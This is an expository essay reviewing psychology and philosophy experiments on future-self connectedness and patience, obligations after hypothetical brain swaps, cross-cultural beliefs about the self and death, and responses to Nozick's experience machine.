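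*Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (Bartels and Rips, 2010) describes an experiment by Pronin and colleagues in which people decided how much of an unpleasant liquid someone should drink for science. Those deciding for themselves next semester chose about as much as those deciding for another participant, and both groups chose more than people who had to drink it straight away. The participants presumably did not doubt that they themselves would be drinking it next semester, although they may simply have underestimated how unpleasant it would be.

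Bartels and Rips asked 39 undergraduates to rate from 0 to 100 how similar they would be to their present selves after various periods of up to 40 years. The students also said, for example, how much money in five years would be worth as much to them as $180 in one year. From each answer the researchers calculated a yearly discount factor:

δ = (earlier amount ÷ later amount)^(1 ÷ years between them).

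A student who values $180 in one year the same as $240 in five has a discount factor of (180/240)^(1/4), or about 0.93, so money loses about 7% of its value to her for each year she waits. The students were less patient over periods in which they expected to change more, with a median correlation within individuals of −0.65.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The students' expected change and their impatience were both greatest in the near future and then levelled off, so anything else that follows the same curve would also correlate with patience. When Bartels and Rips used equal periods of seven years, the median correlation shrank to −0.34. When participants directly rated how much they would change within each period, it was −0.11 and not statistically significant. People who felt closer to their future selves than others did were also not reliably more patient, as Shane Frederick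 had found in 2003.

To separate the effect of change from the effect of time, Bartels and Rips had 36 participants choose payments on behalf of fictional characters. Each character would undergo one drastic change, such as a religious conversion, in 10, 20 or 30 years. On a scale from 1 to 4, patience averaged 2.86 over the periods that contained the change and 3.18 over the others. A smaller difference remained (2.96 against 3.11) when the researchers selected changes that should not affect a character's desire for money or chance of receiving it.

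Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves. As in the experiment on exam cheats, graduating students read that graduation either changes a person's core identity or leaves it fixed. They then chose between a $120 gift certificate soon and a larger one in a year, knowing that a lottery winner would receive one of their choices. In two other experiments, participants judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would remain stable over the next year. Thinking of ten sounds harder, so it might make people doubt their stability.

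| Participants | Manipulation | More connected group | Less connected group | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 graduating students | Text about graduation | Wanted $51 extra to wait a year | Wanted $67 extra | 0.04 |
| 97 undergraduates | Two or ten reasons | Valued $100 in a year at about $65 now | About $48 | 0.10 |
| 71 adults online | Two or ten reasons | Valued $100 in a year at about $66 now | About $54 | 0.06 |

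Partial η² is the share of the variation in patience that the manipulation accounts for, after setting aside other factors in the analysis. These effects are small to moderate. In a further experiment with 118 young adults, the effect was no smaller when participants could put off choosing the shop until the certificate arrived. This result counts against the idea that people who expect to change avoid waiting only because they don't know what they will want.

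It is less clear that the cue about reasons worked only by changing felt connectedness. Among the 97 undergraduates, the cue shifted patience by about two-thirds of a standard deviation but connectedness ratings by only about half a standard deviation. If connectedness were the only route and the ratings measured it well, the effect on patience should have been smaller than the effect on connectedness. Noisy ratings or chance could also explain this.

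Bartels and Urminsky also measured connectedness without trying to influence it. Among 57 students, connectedness had a correlation of 0.29 with patience three weeks later. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 0.51. Later surveys found similar results. *The effect of future self-continuity on intertemporal decision making* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with a stronger sense of continuity discount future rewards less, and *Expected Future Change and Future Self-Connectedness* (Lim, 2024) reports a similar association among 140 people.

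A related finding has failed to replicate. *To Know and to Care* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2015) proposed that how connected people feel to their future selves determines how strongly they react to reminders of what else their money could buy. In a 2026 replication, Chandler and Kline Struhl found that such reminders made people less willing to spend, but the effect was no stronger among people who felt connected to their future selves. This hypothesis differs from the one about patience, so the failure weakens the general theory more than it weakens the 2011 results.

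It is not yet clear that saving depends on psychological traits while fear of pain does not. The result on gift certificates and the null result that Tierney and colleagues reported for anxiety about a root canal might suggest this, but a study of 132 people would miss an effect as large as the one on gift certificates about one time in three.

### Debts after a brain swap

In the first study of *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (2023), Protzko, Tobia and colleagues told 289 Americans about a woman who takes out a $10,000 loan, gets a speeding ticket, and then receives replacement brain tissue after an accident. In one version she wakes having forgotten how to swim, and in the other she has lost her conscience. Participants were more inclined to call her a different person if she had lost her conscience, but the type of loss made no detectable difference to their judgments of what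 she owed. Overall, 87% thought she still had to repay the loan, and 92% thought she had to pay the ticket. Either participants meant by "a different person" only that she had changed, or they think a debt can stay with a body after the person who incurred it is gone.

Protzko and colleagues asked 300 participants to imagine that Jane owes $2,000 and that surgeons swap her brain with Anne's. Participants decided how much the bank should take from the account Jane had before the operation and how much from Anne's. Of the 257 who thought the bank should take something, 50% took it all from Jane's account, 21% took it all from Anne's, and the rest divided it. The researchers interpret the 50% as judging that Jane stays with her body. But someone who thinks Jane now lives in Anne's body could also say that Jane should pay from her own old account, so this result can't distinguish the two views.

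A larger experiment asked some questions that avoid this problem. For example, participants divided a 20-month prison sentence between "John's body with Adam's brain in it" and "Adam's body with John's brain in it". The 1,500 participants resembled the adult population of the United States. The table covers the 77% who passed two checks of whether they understood that memories go with the brain. The last column, obtained by subtraction, includes everyone who divided the burden or benefit between the two men or assigned it to neither.

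| Matter | All to the man with John's mind | All to the man with John's body | Divided or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying John's fine | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Serving John's sentence | 41% | 11% | 48% |
| Driving the car | 25% | 13% | 62% |
| Sleeping with the spouse | 26% | 21% | 53% |

Participants therefore disagreed about each matter, and the pattern of answers varied between matters. Judging by the rows for the fine and the car, at least 23% of people (give or take about eight points) would give different types of answer to those two questions. This may reflect practical considerations rather than a belief that John is in different places for different purposes. A fine can be shared, a prison sentence can deter, and two people who both seem to have a claim to a car might reasonably take turns.

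Protzko and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 laypeople and 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers, and also asked which recovery room John was in. The professionals were more likely to assign obligations to the body, and 40% of them placed John himself with his body, compared with 32% of laypeople. Practical considerations may also explain this difference, since bodies are easier to identify than minds, which matters when collecting debts.

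The correlation between answers about where John was and answers about who should pay the fine was 0.45. For answers about who should work under a contract he had signed, it was 0.44. Protzko and colleagues call this a strong relationship, but many people could still be separating identity from obligation. Noise in the answers could also lower the correlation. If each answer would correlate only 0.6 with itself on a retest, an observed correlation of 0.45 would correspond to an underlying one of 0.75.

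### Concern for a copy

None of this measures how much people care about a copy of themselves. Debts concern what other people may demand, and participants assigned them to strangers in a story. The money-allocation study of fission collected both identity ratings and gifts, but the gifts may only reflect a wish to be fair. The experiments by Everett and colleagues suggest that people can still care about a partner they no longer judge to be the same person, but concern for one's own future self might work differently.

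A direct test would ask people whether a copy would be them and how much pain they would accept now to spare it greater pain later. It would also ask how much they would accept to spare a stranger or their ordinary future self the same pain. If Parfit's view describes ordinary concern, people who deny that the copy is them should still treat it more like a future self than like a stranger.

### Whether concern is steadier than identity

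If verdicts about identity are unstable, a learner might do better to find out whom people care about. Anna can care fully about both Lena and Rita without contradicting herself, but she cannot be identical with both. Concern also comes in degrees, so nobody has to find the exact point in Parfit's series of operations where it stops.

The evidence that concern is steadier is mixed at best. Bartels and Urminsky cite research in which individual discount rates were reasonably reliable on retest. Yet their own participants valued next year's money about a third more after considering two reasons for their own stability instead of ten. These findings are compatible because a retest correlation measures whether people keep their rank in patience, and a cue can shift everyone without changing the ranking. A learner estimating how much someone cares, rather than who cares most, would still pick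 up the cue's effect.

Judgments about obligation are similarly mixed in their stability. Protzko and colleagues found no consistent difference in answers when they described the operation as a brain swap rather than a body swap, so the judgments were stable under at least one change of wording. But in the larger experiment, question order affected answers so inconsistently that the researchers analysed only the first question each person saw.

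These experiments cannot show whether concern for a future self is more stable than judgments of identity. Bartels and Urminsky measured connectedness in one session and patience in the next, and Protzko and colleagues questioned each sample once, so neither team retested both kinds of judgment in the same people. The proposal also treats concern as a single thing, but saving money, fearing pain and accepting a debt may depend on different relations to a future person.

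Steady concern for a future self could still rest on a mistake. Bartels and Urminsky suggest that impatience may be reasonable if people are right about how much they will change. A student who wrongly expects to be a very different person at thirty may consistently decline to save for that age. If a system that learns her preferences treats this one as settled, it will help her neglect a future self who turns out to share most of her values.

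## Culture, religion and beliefs about death

Many of the experiments described so far recruited only Americans, so the results may depend on what Americans believe about souls and death. People elsewhere might answer differently because they have a different concept of a person, or because they share the American concept but hold other beliefs about the world.

Suppose Ruth and Meera both think that a person goes wherever her soul goes, but they disagree about whether a traveller survives teletransportation to Mars. Ruth believes the soul will follow the mind to Mars, and Meera believes it leaves for the afterlife when the scanner destroys the body. They share a concept of "same person" but have different beliefs about souls. Clara has a different concept, that a person is a living body, so she would say the traveller had died even if the traveller's soul reached Mars. A researcher could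 separate these two kinds of disagreement by adding a sentence about where the soul goes and asking again. Ruth and Meera would then agree, but Clara might still disagree with them. None of the cross-cultural studies below includes such a sentence, so we can only infer which kind of difference they found.

### Monastics who deny the self

*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared people from religious traditions with very different teachings about the self. Christians and Hindus traditionally believe in a soul that stays numerically identical throughout life and after death. Buddhists teach that the self is an illusion and that nobody stays numerically identical even from one moment to the next. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015) explains that this teaching has a practical purpose. According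 to the Mahayana tradition, which most Tibetans follow, belief in a self leads people to treat their own interests as special, which is a root of suffering. Someone who gives up the belief should become less selfish and less afraid of death. Parfit also thought that people who stopped believing in an enduring self should fear death less.

Nichols and colleagues questioned Americans, Hindus from around Varanasi in India, Buddhists in Bhutan, lay Tibetans in northern India, and Tibetan monks and nuns in India. Participants rated how connected they would be to themselves in a week, a year and five years. They also rated whether they had a core self that never changes, and how much they feared death because it would destroy the self. On a checklist of reasons not to fear death, they could tick the statement that no self stays the same over time anyway. Thirty Tibetan scholars answered some of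 the questions as a good Buddhist should. The samples ranged from about 520 people for most measures to 1,585 for the fear scale.

| Group | Connectedness (0–100) | Core self (1–7) | Takes comfort in there being no self | Fear of losing the self (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | Christians 0%, nonreligious 9% | Christians 3.11, nonreligious 3.33 |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 |
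| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 |
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | – | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 |

The monastics denied the self almost as firmly as the scholars thought they should, yet they feared its destruction far more than any other group did. (Their total fear of death, which included worries such as the effect on their families, was similar to that of most groups.)

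In another task, participants imagined that they had six months to live and owned the only dose of a medicine. They could take it and live six months longer, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. Even when the stranger would gain more than five years, 72% of the monastics kept the medicine, compared with 34% of Hindus, 31% of nonreligious Americans and 26% of American Christians.

### Why the doctrine did not reduce fear

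Lack of belief in an afterlife can't explain the monastics' fear, because they believed in one as much as the other religious groups did. Nichols and colleagues also doubt that the monastics were insincere about a doctrine so central to their religion. Like Tierney and colleagues, they think people, including monastics, identify with whoever had the experiences they remember. For example, the Tibetan saint Milarepa describes in his autobiography how he found his mother's bones years earlier, and he writes about the grief as his own. The doctrine may therefore persuade monastics that no self passes into the next life, but leave them feeling that one lasts through this life. Death would then threaten the only self they still believe in, whereas Christians and Hindus expect their souls to continue.

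This resembles a distinction that Buddhists make. In their view, philosophical reflection can remove a belief in the self learned from doctrine, but only prolonged meditation can remove the innate sense of self. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study does not test whether Buddhist practice reduces the fear of death.

The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and comparing groups can't show that denying the self makes anyone more afraid. Lay Tibetans also tended to reject a core self but had the lowest average fear of any group surveyed. Monastics differ from lay Tibetans in many ways besides doctrine. The medicine task results also have other possible explanations. For example, Nichols and colleagues mention that monastics may expect to do more good with extra months than a random stranger would.

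The fear scale might have confused participants. It ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", the opposite direction to the scale for the core self, and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. If the monastics had all misread it, their real average would be 8 − 5.74 = 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. They probably didn't, because the medicine task, which used no such scale, also found unusual concern for self-preservation. Repeating the study with the scale running the other way would be an easy check.

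The monastics' answers also show a limit of retesting. A monk who denies the self today will probably deny it next month, because that denial is a tenet of his religion. All the monastics rated their connectedness to themselves in five years at zero ("completely different"), although the question asked about values, beliefs and ideals, and most of them presumably expected to still be Buddhists. The rating looks like a statement of doctrine. It is very stable, but a learner that relied on it would wrongly predict that the monastics were calm about death.

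The Hindus' answers are also puzzling. On average they agreed that they had an unchanging core, but two-thirds took comfort in the thought that no self stays the same. They may have understood "self" as the soul in one question and as the personality in the other.

### Leaving the body

Cohen, Burdett and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Person-Body Reasoning*, asked what people think would remain of them without their bodies. They recruited 147 people in an Oxford café and 154 on Marajó Island in the Brazilian Amazon, where many adults have had little schooling. Participants imagined leaving their bodies without dying, and some also imagined entering a rock or a plant. They then rated from 1 to 6 whether they would still have each of 51 capacities.

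When British and Brazilian participants imagined having no body, the two groups ranked the capacities in much the same order (a correlation of 0.86). Both expected to go on knowing, remembering and hoping, but not to feel feverish or bloated. They differed more about emotions. The British expected to keep feeling anger, fear and disgust, but the Brazilians on average did not.

They also differed about the new bodies. Entering a rock was enough to raise the Brazilians' ratings for bodily capacities such as hunger, but only entering a plant significantly raised the British ratings. Entering a plant also lowered the British ratings for mental capacities from 4.73 to 3.89, but had no such effect in Brazil. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the plant led British participants to think about biology and to judge a plant's biology inadequate for a human mind. Later conversations on Marajó revealed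 no local belief about rocks or plants that would explain the difference.

The average for being able to smell things was almost the same in Oxford (3.63) as on Marajó (3.70), but the answers were spread differently. The standard deviation on Marajó was 2.44, close to the maximum of about 2.5 for a six-point scale, so nearly everyone there must have chosen an answer at or near one end. Slightly over half were sure they would still be able to smell, and the rest were sure they would not. In Oxford the standard deviation was 1.69, which means many more people chose answers in between. The difference in spread may only reflect the procedure, because the British marked a printed scale themselves and the Brazilians pointed to one in front of an interviewer.

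The instructions told participants to imagine that they could exist outside their bodies, so the study can't show whether they believed this was possible. *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism* (Chudek, McNamara and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would think of a mind leaving its body without being told to. The researchers showed an animation to 180 Canadian children, and to 42 children and 38 adults on a remote Fijian island. In the animation, a pentagon named Penny wants some cake but cannot fit through a gap in a wall. She stops moving. A small triangle that has been motionless then starts moving and goes through the gap to the cake. The researchers asked participants to point to Penny, and interpreted pointing to the triangle as a judgment that she had switched bodies.

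The share who pointed to the triangle rose from 10% to 70% as the cues grew stronger. In the strongest cue, the pentagon's eyes vanished and a pair of eyes appeared on the triangle. Moving a bow tie in the same way had no detectable effect. Older participants saw no more switches than younger ones, and Fijians saw somewhat more than Canadians. Among the Fijians, each year of formal education lowered the odds of seeing a switch by about 20%. The published version, *Do minds switch bodies?* (Chudek, 2018), adds that the eyes mattered more to Westernized participants.

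These results count against the theory that people learn to separate minds from bodies through Western education. They are weaker evidence that the tendency is the same everywhere, because a sample of 80 Fijians could easily miss a difference. Accepting a body switch in a cartoon is also very different from believing that it could happen to a person.

### What continues after death

In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues surveyed 10,195 adults in 24 countries. Participants read that a man's grandmother had died and judged whether six of her mental or bodily states continued. For three of these states, the table shows the percentage of participants who thought the state continued.

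| Country | Average religiosity (0–1) | Hunger | Knowledge | Love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.32 | 11% | 50% | 82% |
| Japan | 0.29 | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| India | 0.73 | 28% | 65% | 73% |
| United States | 0.45 | 4% | 50% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 0.23 | 2% | 34% | 55% |
| Morocco | 0.70 | 4% | 33% | 55% |
| Turkey | 0.33 | 2% | 21% | 28% |
| All 24 countries | 0.38 | 5% | 42% | 59% |

In every country, participants judged hunger the least likely of the six states to continue after death and love the most likely, but the percentages varied widely between countries. The more religious participants were, the more states they thought continued. Religiosity can't explain the contrast between China and Turkey, though, because the two samples were about equally religious. The samples came mostly from online panels and universities, so some of the variation may reflect who took part.

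Participants also thought more states would continue when a priest spoke to the grandson and the questions described his grandmother as being with God than when a doctor spoke to him and the questions described her as dead. This is only partly a framing effect, because someone who is with God presumably still exists. Even so, the most common response in most countries was that all six states had stopped. More people professed belief in an afterlife than attributed continuing states to the grandmother, so here, too, professed beliefs were a poor guide to answers about a particular death.

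The stable ranking of capacities in these studies might reflect a shared concept of a person as primarily a mind, or the common knowledge that hunger depends on a stomach. The variation in how many people think anything continues after death looks like a difference in belief about death, since people can share a concept of a person and still disagree about whether anyone survives dying. The Buddhist denial of a core self is the most likely example of a different concept of a person, but the monastics' fear of death suggests that in practice they think of themselves much as other people do.

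### Religion and approval of uploading

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* examined how beliefs about death relate to attitudes toward uploading. The 1,007 participants, all native English speakers, read about the researcher who uploads his own mind and judged whether he had acted morally. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.58 among people who thought nothing survives death, 4.21 among the uncertain, and 3.91 among believers in a soul or an afterlife.

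Participants also rated how much their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things. Those who gave higher ratings approved less, whatever they believed about death, so approval was lowest among believers who also felt that their lives mattered. These associations are modest. The correlation between mattering and approval was −0.19, so mattering accounted for less than 4% of the variation in approval. The analysis was exploratory, and the question about the afterlife came after the story, which may have affected the answers.

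People who expect an afterlife may have no need for uploading, but that alone wouldn't make it wrong. The researchers suggest that believers may see the procedure as suicide, since the man's body collapses, or as a violation of God's authority over life and death. People who feel that their lives matter may already expect to leave a legacy. The researchers tested none of these explanations. The story states that the man survives, so the study also doesn't show that believers doubt his survival.

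In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, religiosity predicted disapproval of uploading in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. Religion may influence people differently in a more secular country, or the Finnish sample may have contained too few very religious people to show an association. Disgust sensitivity and concern for moral purity also predict disapproval.

### What a learner would miss

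A learner trained mainly on answers from English-speaking Westerners could make mistakes that more such answers would not reveal. Christian and nonreligious Americans did not differ detectably in their belief in a core self, so the learner might infer that religion has little influence on such beliefs, but the answers from Tibetans and Bhutanese suggest otherwise. The learner might also expect religious people everywhere to disapprove of uploading, though the Finnish result gives some reason to doubt this. It would probably be right to infer from British answers that people in other countries think love is more likely than hunger to survive death, but it could not learn from those answers that 82% of the Chinese sample and 28% of the Turkish sample think love survives.

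There is too little evidence to say how judgements about survival vary across cultures, because none of these studies asked whether a person survives teletransportation, fission or uploading. A Hindu who believes that souls pass from one body to another might accept that someone could wake up in a computer, or might think that a soul needs a living body. It would be unsafe to infer her answer from her religion, since the monastics' answers about death were the opposite of what their own scholars recommended.

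## The experience machine

The uploading cases leave it unclear who wakes up in the computer, but in Nozick's experience machine, readers are meant to assume that the person floating in the tank is the one who climbed in, and to decide whether life there would be good for her. In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick adds that other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

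His target was hedonism, the theory that pleasure and pain are the only things that in themselves make a person's life go better or worse for her. On this theory, winning a Nobel Prize benefits the winner only through the pleasure it brings.

### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

The argument is best understood as a chain of inferences from what people choose:

1. If hedonism is true, a person of average happiness would do best for herself by plugging in, because the machine would give her far more pleasure than her present life.
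2. The vast majority of reasonable people judge that they would do better to stay out.
3. The best explanation of their judgment is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why reality matters to so many people is that it is good for a person in itself.
5. Hedonism is therefore false.

The fourth step moves from what people value to what is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't follow logically, since most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't may not be making a mistake. The step is more plausible as an inference to the best explanation, but then it works only if there is no better explanation. The argument also threatens any other theory on which only a person's mental states affect her welfare.

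Critics have focused on the second and third premises, which are psychological claims. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) deny both. They argue that the majority disappears when researchers tell the story more carefully, and that a preference for reality does not best explain the original majority.

### Other reasons to stay out

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) lists four things that critics think distort people's answers. People may worry that the machine will malfunction, feel unable to abandon those who depend on them, be horrified by the tank and electrodes, or irrationally prefer the life they already have.

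In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that 66 of the 79 first-year students in New Zealand who read Nozick's story chose reality. A third of those 66 gave explanations that rejected something in the story, and Weijers thought another 10% had let their imaginations run away with them. If these groups don't overlap, excluding them removes about 29 students. About 37 of the remaining 50 (74%) still chose reality, so these mistakes cannot account for the whole majority, at least if the students knew their own reasons, which Weijers doubts was always the case.

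Duties to others are harder to set aside. Some students said they had responsibilities, and a philosopher in a later study said they could not ignore their husband and son. These are good reasons to stay out of the machine, but they don't show that staying out is better for the person who does so. Nozick tells readers to ignore such considerations, but people probably can't do so on request.

A few philosophers have also questioned whether the person in the tank is the one who climbed in. The machine has to erase her memory of entering, and perhaps many other memories if she is to believe that she writes like Proust. Ben Bramble suggests that this might kill her. The worry probably influences few ordinary respondents, because most participants in the experiments by Latham and colleagues judged that they would survive losing all their memories.

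### Status-quo bias

The fourth item on Rowland's list, status-quo bias, has received the most attention. A preference for the status quo is a bias only if it is stronger than the merits of the status quo and the drawbacks of changing it justify. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, demonstrated the bias by giving people different versions of hypothetical decisions. In one version, all the options were new. In others, the decision-maker already had one of them. People chose an option most often when it was the status quo and least often when another option was, although its description was otherwise the same.

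Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, preregistered their plans and repeated four of these decisions with two American samples of 311 and 316 people. They found strong support for the bias when people divided a budget, chose investments or chose between college jobs, but not when they chose the colour of a car.

Staying put can be rational when change takes money or effort, or when its results are uncertain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out the first reason in their stories and still found a preference for the status quo, but someone deciding whether to leave her whole life behind has much more to be uncertain about than someone choosing an investment.

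A common explanation of the bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, puts the ratio at about two to one. Suppose that contact with reality is worth 10 units to Maya and the machine's extra pleasure is worth 15. If she starts in reality, she compares a gain of 15 with a loss that feels like 20, and she stays. If she starts in the machine, she compares a gain of 10 with a loss that feels like 30, and again she stays. She will stay wherever she starts as long as neither good is worth more than twice the other, so her refusal to enter the machine doesn't show which she values more.

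But loss aversion can only magnify a loss. If Maya placed no value on reality and had nothing else to lose, she would plug in. So if loss aversion explains why people refuse the machine, they must think they would lose something of value by entering it, though that might be their friends or home rather than reality itself.

### Waking up in the machine

One way to look for the bias is to reverse the starting point. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to the student's door, explains that the student's whole life has been a computer program, apologises, and offers to unplug them.

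De Brigard varied what students were told about their real life outside the machine. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that 24 students received each version. Of those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. The figure was 50% for those told that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 59% for those told only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew.

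The prison version is weak evidence about status-quo bias. The encyclopedia contrasts the 13% who chose reality in De Brigard's study with the large majority who choose it in Nozick's thought experiment, but the reality those 13% chose was prison. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, because half the students stayed even though leaving offered them both reality and pleasure. With only 24 students, though, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

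In Weijers's test of Nozick's story, 84% of people chose to stay in reality, even though it meant giving up a large amount of pleasure. In De Brigard's study, only 59% chose to stay in the machine when the life outside was merely different. If people cared only about keeping their present life, these two figures should be about the same. The gap is weak evidence that people also value living in reality, because the samples came from different countries and De Brigard's was small.

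Rowland objects that De Brigard's stories keep status-quo bias and only make it favour the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard suggests that risk aversion may also influence the choice. A cautious person would refuse to leave either life for one she knows less about, even if she had no special fondness for her present one.

### Keeping the people one knows

Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students may have had a good reason to stay in the machine, since leaving would have meant losing every relationship and place they knew. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, summarises Smith's view as the claim that people rationally hold on to particular things of value. On this view, a mother who turns down Monaco to stay with her children is acting rationally rather than showing a bias.

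Smith tested the idea on a broader sample from two countries. When leaving meant starting a new life in reality, 71% stayed in the machine. He compared this with a version in which the real world contained the same people and places, so people lost nothing by leaving. Weijers accepts that losing familiar people and places may have greatly increased the apparent bias in De Brigard's results, but he thinks some bias would remain. He also objects that people give up nothing to choose reality in Smith's second version, so their choice shows very little about how much they value it.

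Smith's reply defends the students' rationality, but it doesn't obviously help Nozick. The stories don't specify whether the children in the machine are simulations or conscious people plugged into the same program. If they are simulations, a mother who stays for their sake wants to keep the experience of her family even after learning that it was never real, which hedonists can easily explain. If she assumes that they are conscious people, she values real relationships, and the machine provides them.

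Weijers later tested how much relationships matter when people start in reality. Participants in his 2018 survey imagined being offered a permanent place in a machine that would give them far more enjoyable experiences, including contact with improved versions of their favourite people. They had to say what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on others. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% thought they should accept. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines, and 68% thought they should accept.

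The gap of 26 percentage points suggests that many people who refuse the machine want to stay with particular people. Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but the survey measured how many people refused, not how much each of them valued reality. The addition also means that everyone a participant trusts has chosen the machine, which is a recommendation that some participants may have followed.

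In the first group, people who felt more depressed or were more interested in virtual reality were more willing to plug in. Someone whose life contains little pleasure could reasonably find the machine more attractive. Weijers warns that he did not correct for the many traits he tested, and neither association was detectable in the second group.

### Choosing for Boris

Weijers's 2012 experiment used another way to reduce people's preference for the life they already have. Each student received one of seven stories. In one, they advised a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, switching without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, though neither is clearly his status quo, and he will forget having chosen.

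A narrow majority, 54.5%, thought that Boris should choose the machine. (Rowland reports 82 participants, but Weijers's notes give 77, and 54.5% is 42 of 77.) With a sample this small, the result is compatible with an even split, so Weijers concludes that the story gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

It is less clear which change to the story made the difference. Weijers's slides divide a 40-point gap between Nozick's story and the Boris story into three steps: 16 points for removing irrelevant factors, 12 for choosing for a stranger, and 12 for dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. In the paper, the gap is 38 points. The last 12 points match the result of a 2011 experiment with slightly different wording, in which 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past and 45 of 93 chose it for an ordinary stranger. That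 difference was borderline significant (one-tailed p = .051). Among the 2012 students, dividing the past appears to have made almost no difference (p = .457). Most of the change therefore seems to have come from removing irrelevant factors and from choosing for a stranger.

Rowland's main objection is that Boris's two lives are not equally pleasant. A participant who thinks reality and pleasure are both good in themselves is not a hedonist, but she might still send Boris to the machine because she thinks a vastly more enjoyable life there outweighs a dull one outside. Even someone who valued reality very highly might plug in to escape a life of torment.

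To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and half of Boris's best experiences had happened in each. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 (90%) thought he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine was safer or more pleasant.

Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. According to the encyclopedia, this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that people who were indifferent should have divided about equally between the options, and that only one of the 73 described the choice as making no difference. The first part of this reply is weak, because someone who is almost sure that reality has no value in itself still has a reason to choose it if she gives up nothing by doing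 so, since she might be wrong. But most participants explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself, and someone who chose reality only to break a tie wouldn't give that explanation.

Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much. Testing that requires a case where people have to give something up to choose reality. In Weijers's version, Boris would lose a great deal of enjoyment by choosing reality, and about 45% of students still thought he should.

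### Pills and pure pleasure

Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, which is more familiar. In their short version of Nozick's story, 29% of participants chose pleasure, compared with 53% when a pill provided the pleasant experiences. They also tested a pill that improves a person's overall functioning.

The 24-point increase might mean that much of the resistance to the machine is to its tanks and electrodes. It might also arise because the pill leaves people in contact with the world. Someone who takes it still sees her real friends and does her real job, and only her feelings about them change. The encyclopedia argues that she is choosing between pleasure and appropriate feelings, not between pleasure and reality. A pill that produced a complete imaginary world would separate the two explanations, because it would be as easy to take as the other pill but would cut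 people off from reality as completely as the machine.

Inglis (2021) instead removed the simulated world, asking participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides nothing but constant, pure pleasure. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that people should want to achieve. The result seems to count against hedonism, but the question is about everyone's future, which invites moral judgment. Participants may also have imagined the machine as boring, although constant pleasure rules out boredom.

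### Whether philosophers do better

If ordinary people misunderstand the story, philosophers might be better judges of it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 76.9% of the philosophers who answered the question said they would not enter the machine, and 13.3% said they would. Weijers's students gave similar answers. But the question was only whether they would enter, so the results don't distinguish philosophers who would stay out for their children's sake from those who thought the machine would be bad for them.

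Guido Löhr tested in 2018 whether philosophers are better than laypeople at ignoring irrelevant details in the experience machine story. Philosophers also answered inconsistently across several versions of the story, and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story or added something to it; one philosopher was concerned that a girlfriend would be sad.

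People can give different answers to different versions without contradicting themselves. A woman might reject the machine for herself but recommend it to a stranger because she has a family and knows of nobody who would miss him. Löhr's results are still evidence against treating the philosophers' 76.9% as a more reliable measurement of the same judgment. Philosophers may also have learned which answer to give, since textbooks long presented the machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism.

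### Reality, pleasure and the present life

Three considerations recur in these experiments: whether a life is real, how pleasant it is, and whether it is the life one already has. The first always counts against the machine, but the other two count for it in some stories and against it in others.

| Story | Present life | More pleasant option | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's story, New Zealand students | Reality | Machine | 16% |
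| Short version of Nozick's story | Reality | Machine | 29% |
| Offer of a permanent place, Americans online | Reality | Machine | 42% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison | Machine | Machine | 87% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | Machine | Reality | 50% |
| Already in the machine, real life merely different | Machine | Not stated | 59% |
| Boris, machine more enjoyable | Half and half | Machine | 55% |
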